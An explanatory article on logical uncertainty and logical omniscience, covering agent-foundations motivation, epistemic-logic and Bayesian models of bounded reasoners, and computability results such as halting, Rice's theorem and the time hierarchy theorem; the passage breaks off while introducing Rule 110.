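# Logical uncertainty and logical omniscience: why the consequences of a fully specified design are hard to know

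## What can be unknown about a system whose design is fully known?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. The usual example is a computer program. Someone can understand every line of a program and still not know what it will print, because they have not done enough calculation to find out. The problem involves logic, probability theory and computer science, and it is a standing topic in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers mathematically.

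Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, introduce logical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. A person who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure about the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person didn't see, or the computer may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit in the decimal expansion of pi is odd or even, which the person hasn't worked out.

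Doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about how the world is, and someone has to look at the coin to resolve it. Doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty. Someone could resolve it by calculating from a formula for pi, given enough time, without any new information about the outside world. Bayes' theorem is a well-understood rule for revising a probability after an observation, but standard probability theory has no matching rule for the digit.

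The two kinds of doubt differ in that thought alone can settle the digit but never the coin. Observation can remove both kinds, so it doesn't distinguish them. The person could watch the output wire, or look the digit up in a table and trust whoever printed it.

An ordinary laptop can compute pi as far as the digit in this example in about a second, so anyone who doesn't know the digit can easily find out. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives a harder case, which is whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 10<sup>100</sup>). With the known methods, the number of steps needed to find a digit grows at least as fast as the digit's position, so no computer could find this one. Most people would still say that the chance of "odd" is about one half, which is reasonable even though the answer is not a matter of chance.

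Real situations usually mix the two. In poker, a player's ignorance of the opponent's cards is empirical, while ignorance of how often a given pair of cards wins is logical, because the rules and the deck determine it. In chess the whole position is visible, so a player who can't tell whether White has a forced win lacks only computation.

### Programs and their trajectories

A program is a finite list of instructions precise enough for a machine to follow without judgement. The state of the machine is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next, such as the contents of its memory and its place in the instructions. A system is specified when somebody has written down its rules and starting state completely. Its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through from that start.

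A very small example is a machine that holds a number below 100. At each step it squares the number and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 3, its trajectory is 3, 9, 81, 61, 21, 41, after which 81, 61, 21 and 41 repeat forever.

To find the number the machine holds after a million steps, one can do a million squarings, or notice that the machine repeats itself every four steps and work out the answer, 21, by mental arithmetic. Either way, the answer comes from the rules alone. But a person who had just read the rules and hadn't yet spotted the cycle would know the design completely without knowing the answer. Knowing a design doesn't mean knowing a shortcut to its later states. Some programs have no useful shortcut, and where one exists it can be hard to find.

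### Sentences, theories and proofs

Studying this kind of ignorance requires a way to state a fact about a computation without first running it, and logic provides one. A sentence is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false, for instance "after 1,000,000 steps the machine holds 21". Writing that sentence takes a few seconds, however long the machine takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues stress the same point about a sentence like "f(3) > 4", which requires the definition of f to write but not the value of f(3). So a reasoner can have an opinion about an output long before being able to compute it.

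A theory is a set of axioms, which are sentences that serve as starting points for proving other sentences. Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, each step in a proof must follow fixed rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure must be able to check it. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

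The theory that comes up most often is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A handful of its axioms say how counting, addition and multiplication work. The rest are instances of induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x+1)] → ∀x φ(x)

In words, if zero has some property φ, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA contains one such axiom for every property that its language can express. It therefore has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

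PA can describe programs as well as numbers, because numbers can encode a machine's states. If a program always finishes and returns a number, PA proves each correct statement of the form "on input n the program returns y". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a physical example, a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. One can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the ball lands in the top chute.

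The squaring machine shows how much proofs of the same fact can differ in length. One proof in PA that the machine holds 21 after a million steps writes out all million squarings. Another shows by induction that the machine returns to 81 every four steps, and then finishes in a few lines. A reasoner who lacks the short proof may well have to use the long one.

A sentence is provable in a theory if the theory has a proof of it, refutable if the theory has a proof of its negation, and independent if the theory has neither. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that a theory has independent sentences if it is consistent (it never proves both a sentence and its negation), a mechanical procedure can identify its axioms, and it covers a certain amount of arithmetic. Independence is relative to a theory, because adding an independent sentence as a new axiom gives a new theory that proves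 it in one line.

Most logical uncertainty comes from lacking a proof that exists, rather than from the incompleteness that Gödel's theorem describes. The 87,653rd digit of pi, the googolth digit and the squaring machine all give sentences that PA either proves or refutes. Independence matters mainly for questions such as whether a program ever stops, where there may be no proof to find.

In ordinary cases, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Computer scientists measure this by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most "a polynomial function of the size of its input" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*). For an input of size n = 100, a program that takes n² steps takes 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10<sup>30</sup>. Polynomial time is a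 rough stand-in for "feasible", and sometimes a poor one, because a program that takes n⁵⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time.

An input's size is its length as written, so a short question can require a very long calculation. For example, when asking for the digit of pi at a given position, the position 87,653 takes five digits to write and a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) takes 101, so the second input is about twenty times as long as the first. But a method whose number of steps grows at least in proportion to the position has to do at least 10<sup>95</sup> times as much work.

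### Degrees of belief, and choice

Probability in this field means degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A single digit of pi has no frequency, so a probability assigned to it can only describe the reasoner's confidence. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this probability as a price. If a ticket pays $1 if a sentence turns out true and nothing otherwise, a reasoner who would buy or sell it at 75 cents believes the sentence to degree 0.75.

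They also ask the reasoner to keep her beliefs in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a written-out sum of fourteen ones is even, and one could argue about whether they "knew" before counting. The spreadsheet removes this ambiguity because her belief on a given day is defined as whatever is in that day's column. Anything she could work out with more time belongs in a later column.

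Theorists turn a reasoner into an agent by adding a utility function and a rule of choice to its beliefs. The utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The rule is normally to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

Suppose a bet on the box with the pi digit costs $4 and pays $10 if the digit is even, and that utility is just money. An agent that gives "even" a probability of one half expects to gain 0.5 × $10 − $4 = $1, so it should take the bet. If it computed the digit first, it would take the bet only if the digit is even, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $6 = $3. The calculation is therefore worth up to $2 to this agent.

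The standard theory cannot account for that $2 because it assumes that agents are logically omniscient. They are already certain of every consequence of what they know, so they can never learn anything from a calculation. The sums above violated this assumption by giving a probability of one half to a sentence that PA either proves or refutes. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950, and in 1967 Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would include the cost of thinking.

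### How the problem came into agent foundations

The agenda with the two-chute box came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of very capable AI. Soares and Fallenstein listed logical uncertainty as one of four topics that theorists would have to understand to design highly reliable agents. They argued that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty nearly all the time, whenever it considers where a plan leads, what a piece of software will do or what an observation implies. They worried most about an agent that modifies itself, because the outcome then depends on how well it judges the behaviour of a program it has written but not yet run.

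In January 2015 MIRI released *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, a companion report by Soares and Fallenstein. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* announcement, describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program "without knowing what the program outputs". They added that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet existed.

In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein use an analogy to chess to explain why a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful, even though people manage well enough with rules of thumb. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but the idea of it makes practical chess programs intelligible. Soares and Fallenstein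 wanted something similar for reasoning in general. The analogy seems a fair basis for hoping that such a theory would help, but a weak one for predicting that it will. They conceded much of this themselves, noting that practice often comes before theory and that they didn't know how closely probabilities over logical sentences would resemble the reasoning of a realistic agent.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, gave a more basic reason to expect the problem by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows which button presses lead to which pictures on the screen, so all of his uncertainty is empirical. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it and cannot trace out everything it will do. She might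 know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions of her universe, leaving no facts about its design to learn, and still be able to infer the consequences only very roughly.

Research since then has pursued three questions. One is why prediction is hard even when all the rules are known, and when a reasoner can find a shortcut like the four-step cycle instead of running the program to the end. Another is what good beliefs would look like before anyone has a proof. Some requirements seem obvious. If a program returns a single number, the claims "it returns 0 on input 7" and "it returns 1 on input 7" exclude each other, and a reasoner who sees this should give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, even if they can't run the program. But Garrabrant and colleagues, who collected seventeen such requirements from the literature, say a major obstacle is that nobody is sure what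 would count as a solution.

Careless reasoning about how to act on such beliefs quickly goes wrong, as an example from the LessWrong wiki shows. An agent considering a bet on the googolth digit of pi assigns probability one half each to odd and even. One of the two is false; call it Q. In classical logic a contradiction implies anything, so Q, together with the axioms, implies that the bet will pay a billion dollars. Since Q has probability one half, the agent concludes that the bet is worth at least $500 million. The probability of one half looks harmless. The trouble seems to come from using ordinary logic to work out what would happen in a case that is in fact impossible. An agent with a fixed program faces much the same difficulty whenever it compares its options, since the program will produce only one of them.

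## Why do standard models of belief assume that an agent knows every consequence?

Logical omniscience is usually a side effect of choosing a convenient way to represent knowledge or probability in a model of belief. It can be derived in a few lines from either the model of knowledge that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962 or the ordinary axioms of probability.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

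Hintikka's model defines what an agent knows in terms of the possible worlds she can't rule out. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) describes a version in which a modeller lists the possible worlds and marks the ones the agent considers possible. The agent knows a sentence if it is true in all the marked worlds. Someone in a windowless office considers both rainy and dry worlds possible, so she doesn't know whether it is raining.

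Now suppose that she knows A, and that B follows from A. Since she knows A, it is true in every world she considers possible. To say that B follows from A is to say that no possible world makes A true and B false. So B is also true in every world she considers possible, and by the definition she knows it. A tautology, which is a sentence true by logic alone, holds in every world, so she knows all of those too. Halpern and Pucella write the rule about consequences as

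(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ

where K stands for "the agent knows that". Logicians say that her knowledge is closed under consequence.

The derivation works no matter how long it would take to reason from A to B. Skipper and Bjerring illustrate this in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture follows from the Peano axioms, then in Hintikka's model everyone who believes the axioms already believes the conjecture. The model also handles cryptography badly, as Halpern and Pucella point out. Some codes are secure only because attackers can't factor large numbers, but a logically omniscient attacker would know the factors of any number as soon as they read it.

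### Certainty about every theorem

Probability theory seems less demanding because it allows degrees of belief. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) states its axioms for sentences. Tautologies have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

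The last of these rules follows from the others. If A implies B, then B is true either together with A or without it, and those two cases exclude each other. So

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

because no probability is negative.

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd. Then PA proves that it is odd, using finitely many axioms. Let A be the conjunction of those axioms. An agent who is certain of the axioms has P(A) = 1, and since A implies that the digit is odd, she must give "the digit is odd" probability 1 too. The same argument applies to 1 + 1 = 2, so she must be equally sure of both. If the digit is even, she must give "odd" probability 0. In either case, the natural answer of one half violates the rules of probability.

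### Evidence that everyone already had

Omniscience also undermines the usual Bayesian account of how evidence supports a theory. On that account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if learning e would raise the probability of h, that is, if P(h|e) > P(h), where P(h|e) = P(h and e) / P(e). Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that old evidence can never meet this condition. If an agent is already certain of e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h and e) = P(h), so P(h|e) = P(h).

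His example was the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity gives the right figure. Physicists regard this as strong support for Einstein's theory, but under the formula it adds no support at all.

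Einstein seems to have learned a logical fact, that his equations imply the advance of Mercury's perihelion. A logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as it wrote the equations down. In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed a way to let agents learn such facts. He added the sentence "h entails e" to the agent's language and treated it as a basic sentence with no internal structure, so the axioms of probability don't determine its probability.

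Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out the four cases that are possible when e is certain, since h may be true or false and so may "h entails e". Suppose a physicist gives probability 0.2 to both being true, 0.1 to h alone, 0.2 to the entailment alone and 0.5 to neither. Her probability for h is 0.3. Discovering the entailment leaves two cases, with starting probabilities that total 0.4. The case where h is true accounts for half of that total, so her probability for h rises to 0.5. If she had instead given the four cases 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same discovery would have lowered her probability for h from 0.3 to 0.25. So Garber's repair allows a logical discovery to support a theory, but whether it does depends on the starting probabilities.

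Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that Garber's agents are still omniscient about everything they can build from their basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, have an example that shows how much this asks. Let S mean that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S ∧ ¬W) ∨ S) ∧ (¬(W ∧ S) ∧ ((S ∧ W) ∨ W))

This is a contradiction. The part before the main "and" amounts to S, the last part amounts to W, and the part between them denies that both hold. Most people need a minute to see this, but Garber's agent must immediately give the sentence probability 0. Skipper and Bjerring add, I think rightly, that people overlook consequences because reasoning takes effort, and that restricting the language doesn't account for this.

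### Betting against someone who can factor

One reason to keep the axioms despite these problems is that assuming omniscience is harmless in the simplest applications. In Pettigrew's example, someone watches twenty tosses of a coin to choose between two hypotheses about its bias. She can easily survey all the logical relations that matter.

The more serious reason is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own probabilities but together lose her money in every possible case. An agent who gives probability 0.5 to a theorem T will sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if T is true. Since T is true in every possible world, she always has to pay the dollar and loses 50 cents.

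The trick also works on sentences that are neither theorems nor contradictions. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a whole number. An agent gives probability 0.4 to "it is divisible by 1,001" and 0.3 to "it is divisible by 13". A bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on the first sentence for 40 cents and buys a $1 ticket on the second from her for 30 cents, so she is down 10 cents before anyone opens the envelope.

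| Divisible by 1,001? | Divisible by 13? | Ticket she bought | Ticket she sold | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.10 |
| No | Yes | $0 | −$1 | −$1.10 |
| No | No | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Yes | No | +$1 | $0 | +$0.90 |

Only the bottom row is good for her, and it can't happen because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. The bookmaker's only advantage is that he knows this arithmetic and she doesn't; he has no inside information about the envelope. If he didn't know it either, he would have no reason to think the bets were safe, just as a bookmaker who didn't know whether T was a theorem wouldn't know whether to buy or sell tickets on it.

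James Joyce gave a related argument in 1998 that replaces money with accuracy. If an agent's probabilities break the axioms, some other set of probabilities is closer to the truth in every possible world. For the theorem T, a probability of 1 is always closer than 0.5. This argument is better for anyone who doesn't care about bets, but it has the same weakness, because it also leaves the bottom row out of the comparison.

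### Hacking's larger set of possibilities

Ian Hacking published a replacement for the standard rules in 1967, the same year Savage asked for an extension of them. Hacking proposed running the Dutch book argument over the worlds that are personally possible for the agent, which Pettigrew describes as those she hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. For an agent who hasn't factored 1,001, the bottom row of the table is still personally possible. For all she can tell, the two bets could make her money, so accepting them isn't irrational.

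Pettigrew uses three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B", to show how the demands on an agent grow as she learns. Before she has looked at the form of C, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, so she may assign any probabilities, even ones that make C less likely than A. Once she notices what C means, four combinations remain. Her probability for C must now be at least as high as for A and for B, and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, three combinations remain, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B), as in the ordinary additivity axiom.

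But nothing obliges her to notice. Hacking refused to say that even trivial consequences must count as ruled in, because he thought such conditions led "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". So an agent may be surer of "it is raining" than of "it is raining or snowing" as long as she hasn't put the two together. Hacking hoped that bookmakers who know no more logic than the agent could still discipline her. Eells replied that such a bookmaker would overlook exactly what she overlooks, so no inconsistency is too obvious for a rational person to miss. (Garrabrant and colleagues later used a related idea in logical induction, where the reasoner has to withstand only traders that run fast algorithms.)

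### Four ways to loosen the model of knowledge

Computer scientists also had to deal with omniscience in Hintikka's model, and Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of doing so. The most direct is the syntactic approach, in which the modeller lists the sentences that the agent knows. The list might contain "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" but leave out "the match is off". Such a list can represent any gap in the agent's knowledge, but it doesn't explain the gap. One refinement generates the list by applying an incomplete set of inference rules to some initial sentences.

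Under the awareness approach, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible and she is aware of it. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice, who wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know or care what method Eve uses. She can assign some probability to worlds in which Eve is aware of the message's contents and the rest to worlds in which Eve isn't.

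If Alice does know Eve's method, she can model Eve's knowledge as algorithmic knowledge, where an agent knows whatever her algorithm answers "yes" to. A standard model of an attacker in computer security, due to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, has such an algorithm. It can split joined messages and open an encrypted one if it has the key, but it can't break the encryption. Eve therefore knows an encrypted message if she has intercepted both it and its key, but not if she lacks the key, even when a long enough calculation would reveal the contents.

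Another approach, which Hintikka himself came to favour in 1975, is to include impossible worlds in the model. Suppose Alice doesn't know whether some large number n is prime. We can naturally describe her as considering two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it isn't. One of them is logically impossible, but the model includes it anyway. If she is unsure about k numbers, there are 2ᵏ worlds, all but one of them impossible, and she rules some out whenever she finishes a calculation. An awareness model could use a single world in which n is prime and Alice is unaware of it. That describes her inability to answer the question, but not that the other answer seems possible to her.

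All four approaches are very permissive. Halpern and Pucella report that, for any finite list of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences, provided that she is not required to consider any logically possible world possible. She could know "A and B" without knowing A.

Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ when beliefs have probabilities. In an awareness model, the probabilities still obey every axiom, which brings omniscience back, since two equivalent sentences always have the same probability, however hard it is to see that they are equivalent. In an impossible-worlds model, a sentence's probability only has to lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can believe almost anything to almost any degree. For example, P(A) and P(not A) can add up to more than 1, because some impossible world may make both true.

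### Obvious steps add up

One might hope to compromise by asking agents to respect only the obvious consequences of what they believe. Elga and Rayo give a short proof that this can't work. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, … , Aₙ in which each one obviously implies the next. An agent who respects every link has

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ)

and therefore P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), even if nobody could see directly that A₁ implies Aₙ.

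The squaring machine from the previous section is an example. Given its rule, "it holds 81 after two steps" obviously implies "it holds 61 after three", which obviously implies "it holds 21 after four", and so on. An agent who is certain of the starting number and respects each of these small steps must be certain that the machine holds 21 after a million steps. Any proof made of simple steps gives a chain like this.

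Skipper and Bjerring make the same argument about impossible worlds. If a world contains A but lacks B, a consequence of A, then it must violate at least one simple step in the derivation of B from A. A world that obeys all the simple steps therefore obeys the whole of logic. Making the worlds obey a weaker logic doesn't help, because the agent is then omniscient about that logic, and people aren't omniscient about weak logics either.

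Every approach so far faces this dilemma. If the rules require an agent's beliefs to include their simplest consequences, she becomes logically omniscient, and if they don't, she can be very bad at logic without breaking them. But the chain argument assumes that a single set of probabilities must satisfy every link at once, and both of the more recent proposals exploit this assumption.

### Information that is out of reach

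Elga and Rayo introduce their proposal with a story about Dr. Watson. Moriarty will set off a bomb in a few seconds unless Watson solves a hard logic problem, and the answer is on a note beside him. It is obviously reasonable for him to look at the note. But under the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking is wasted.

Elga and Rayo suggest that people have different information available in different circumstances. Two people are working on a crossword clue for a six-letter word ending in MT. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would agree, if asked, that it is an English word ending in MT, but only one of them can fill in the answer. Elga and Rayo describe the other solver with an access table, in which each row pairs a circumstance with a set of probabilities. She gives a high probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling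 in the row for doing the crossword with the word in mind, and a low probability in the row for doing it without the word in mind. In each circumstance, she should take the action with the highest expected utility according to that row.

To count as logically competent, she must treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly in each row, but only for the sentences she has in mind there. The steps of a long proof can then be in different rows, so she doesn't combine them until she thinks them through. Suppose Moriarty offers Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if the long sentence about sun and wind is true. At first Watson thinks it may well be true. He then looks at its parts one at a time, updating every row of his table with what he notices. By the end every row gives the sentence probability 0, and he declines. He can decide whether to go through these steps as he would decide anything else,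 by comparing expected utilities.

This seems to me the best answer to the dilemma among the proposals here, because under it an agent is at fault only for mistakes about what it is attending to. It has some awkward results, though, including one that Elga and Rayo report from Sinan Dogramaci. A poker player who is thinking about "the next card is an ace" and "the next card is a heart" must immediately give "ace or heart" a probability of exactly 16/52, even though many sensible players would need a moment to correct for the ace of hearts.

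A deeper worry is that each row may misdescribe what a person is unsure about. A row contains a coherent set of probabilities over possible worlds, and the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world. So within a row, someone who doubts a logical truth is treated as unsure how words like "and" and "or" work. Elga and Rayo reply that a person's beliefs depend on the whole table, so they needn't match the probabilities in any one row. Still, it is odd to price a bet on whether n is prime by treating doubt about a number as doubt about language.

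### Counting the steps of an inference

Skipper and Bjerring describe an agent's logical competence in terms of what she can infer next. Her probabilities at any one moment can be as incoherent as impossible worlds allow, but she can carry out up to n inference steps with a given set of rules. For example, if the only rule is that a conjunction implies its parts, it takes two steps to get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A. An agent with n = 1 can make either step but not both at once, so the chain argument fails.

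Skipper and Bjerring's main theorem is that if B follows from A within n steps and the agent gives A probability x, then there is some n-step piece of reasoning after which she gives B at least x. Similarly, she can become certain of any tautology that she can prove in n steps. Skipper and Bjerring have to redefine conditional probability, because an impossible world can make A true and B true without making "A and B" true. They define P(A|B) as the share of the probability of worlds where B is true that belongs to worlds where A is also true, and Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

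The theorem concerns what she could come to believe, so it doesn't limit what she believes before she starts reasoning. She may assign a probability of 0.9 to rain and 0.2 to "rain or snow", and if someone offers her a bet at that moment, she will price it badly. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that the theory describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring largely accept this. They doubt that a formal theory ought to demand particular inferences, since someone who drew every conclusion within reach would fill her mind with trivia.

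The word "some" in the theorem is also a problem. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describes a method for factoring the product of two primes that picks two smaller primes at random. In a sense, the method "can" factor the number in one step, because it might guess right. Similarly, Skipper and Bjerring count a conclusion as within reach of an agent with n = 10 if it has a ten-step proof, even if she would never find that proof among all the ten-step sequences open to her. The effort of finding the proof is what matters in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turns to complexity theory to address this, and Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, proposes a framework that models the effort an agent's inferences take as she follows a chosen strategy.

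### Is omniscience a proper ideal?

Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that nothing is wrong with the axioms, contrary to what all these repairs assume. On his view, rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. As Pettigrew presents the reasoning, we should believe whatever we have reason to believe, and the truth of a tautology is always a reason to believe it. People fall short of this standard, as they do of moral ones, but that doesn't make it the wrong standard. Thomason offers a more practical defence. Psychologists often make good progress by assuming that the mind finds near-optimal solutions, and scientists normally keep a theory with known limits until they have a better one, which he didn't think anyone was close to having.

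This ideal may be fine as a description of perfection, but it doesn't help Watson, because the only advice it yields is to write down the correct answer. It also has an odd implication for people who are learning logic. In Pettigrew's example, a student works through a truth table for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. She is less than certain at the start and becomes more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. This looks like an example of good reasoning, but under the ideal she is irrational until she finishes the table.

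Pettigrew's own answer builds on Hacking and treats logical learning like any other learning, as ruling out worlds. Suppose the student's probabilities are 1/4 for A, 2/3 for B and 3/4 for "A or B". One way to get these figures is to give 2/12 to both being true, 1/12 to A alone, 6/12 to B alone and 3/12 to neither. If she calculates that A and B can't both be true, she drops the first case and rescales the others. Her new probabilities are 1/10 for A, 6/10 for B and 7/10 for "A or B". Pettigrew proves that if her plan for responding to such discoveries doesn't have this form, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against her from bets made before and after the discovery.

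A lazy agent could still avoid all criticism by never thinking. Pettigrew responds with a 1967 theorem of I. J. Good's, which shows that an agent should never expect free information to make her decisions worse, and should expect it to improve them if it might change her mind. Since thinking takes time and effort, she should do it when the expected gain outweighs them. In the earlier bet on the digit of pi, the calculation was worth $2 and took a laptop about a second, so it would be silly to skip it, but nobody can blame her for not computing the googolth digit. A logic teacher who is unsure that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" is irrational, because checking would take her almost no effort, while a beginner might have an excuse. This answers Eells's complaint about obvious mistakes without requiring Pettigrew to define "obvious".

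It also partly supports the defenders of the ideal. If thinking took no time or effort, an agent ought to know every logical truth. She needn't know every empirical truth, because observation would still take time or effort. Smithies's contrast between logic and observation therefore holds for such an agent, but not for one whose thinking takes time or effort.

This approach has a weakness, because the agent has to estimate the value of thinking from the probabilities she already has. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure, for no reason, that the digit of pi is odd. By her own figures, calculating the digit has a one in a thousand chance of gaining her the $6 that the bet pays if the digit is even. The calculation is therefore worth about half a cent to her, and she may reasonably not bother. Most people would say that she should have started with a probability of one half, but none of the rules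 that Hacking and Pettigrew propose requires this.

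## Why can the behaviour of a specified system be hard to compute?

The squaring machine described earlier has a short rule and also a shortcut, because it repeats itself every four steps. The Collatz rule is just as short, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it. Take a whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Starting from 26, the trajectory is

26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1

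so it reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, and the number climbs to 9,232 at step 77 before it comes down. Starting from 28 takes only 18, because that trajectory runs into 26 after eight steps.

The same one-line rule produces all three trajectories, but reading the rule doesn't reveal which starting numbers will take many steps to reach 1. Mathematicians can estimate the length of a typical path, but they haven't proved that every path reaches 1. A program that applies the rule until it reaches 1 might therefore run forever on some input.

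### Halting

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input.

Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. Given the text of any program P and any input x, H always finishes and returns "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if it doesn't. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H returns "yes" and stops if H returns "no".

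When D runs on its own text, it either halts, which means H wrongly returned "no", or runs forever, which means H wrongly returned "yes". H is wrong about D in both cases, so no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

For any proposed checker H, the proof shows how to write a program D that H gets wrong. Someone who has studied H may still know what D does, and a better checker could get D right, but that checker would get another program built in the same way wrong.

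One can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but a program that is still running after a year might yet halt. A proof that it never halts would settle the matter, but Turing's result implies that, unless Peano arithmetic (PA) proves falsehoods, some programs run forever without PA being able to prove it. If PA proved every true sentence of the form "P never halts on x" and no false ones, a computer could run P on x and search through PA's proofs at the same time, and one of the two would eventually give an answer. This method would decide halting for every program and input, which Turing proved impossible.

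Other questions about programs are hard for the same reason. Suppose a program could check whether any given program returns 0 on every input. To find out whether P halts on x, we could write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then returns 0. If P halts on x, Q returns 0 on every input, and otherwise Q never returns anything. Running the checker on Q would therefore tell us whether P halts on x, which no program can determine for every P and x.

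Henry Gordon Rice generalised this argument in 1953. His theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever returning a negative number. No program can correctly determine whether any given program has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, or of a limited run, such as halting within a thousand steps, which can be checked by reading the program or running it up to the limit.

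### Programs that are certain to stop

Turing's theorem doesn't apply to most of the questions in the earlier sections, because they were about computations that finish, such as finding a digit of pi. The relevant result is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, it states that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, there are yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in about 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n but that no program can answer in polynomial time.

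The proof adds a time limit to the argument about halting. Let D take the text of a program P, of length n, and run P on that text for at most 2ⁿ steps. If P answers "yes" or "no" in time, D returns the opposite answer, and if time runs out, D returns "no". Suppose that some polynomial-time program R always gave the same answers as D. Adding lines that do nothing would lengthen R without changing its answers. Since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any polynomial, a long enough version of R, run on its own text, would finish within D's time limit. D would then return the opposite of R's answer for that text, which contradicts the assumption. So no polynomial-time program always gives the same answers as D.

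D is an artificial program, but the theorem also has consequences for familiar problems. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of chess on an n × n board. Every problem solvable in exponential time translates efficiently into a question about such a game, so no polynomial-time program can play it perfectly for every n. For most systems people care about, nobody has such a proof. Mathematicians usually have to argue instead that a shortcut would be surprising, because it would also give a shortcut for many other problems.

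### Rule 110

Rule 110 is a good example of such an argument. It is a cellular automaton, meaning a row of cells that all update at once according to what is in the neighbouring cells. Each cell holds 0 or 1. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule in words: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right holds 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides hold 1. Everything else stays the same. Starting with a single 1 among endless 0s, the first few rows are

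1
11
111
1101
11111
110001

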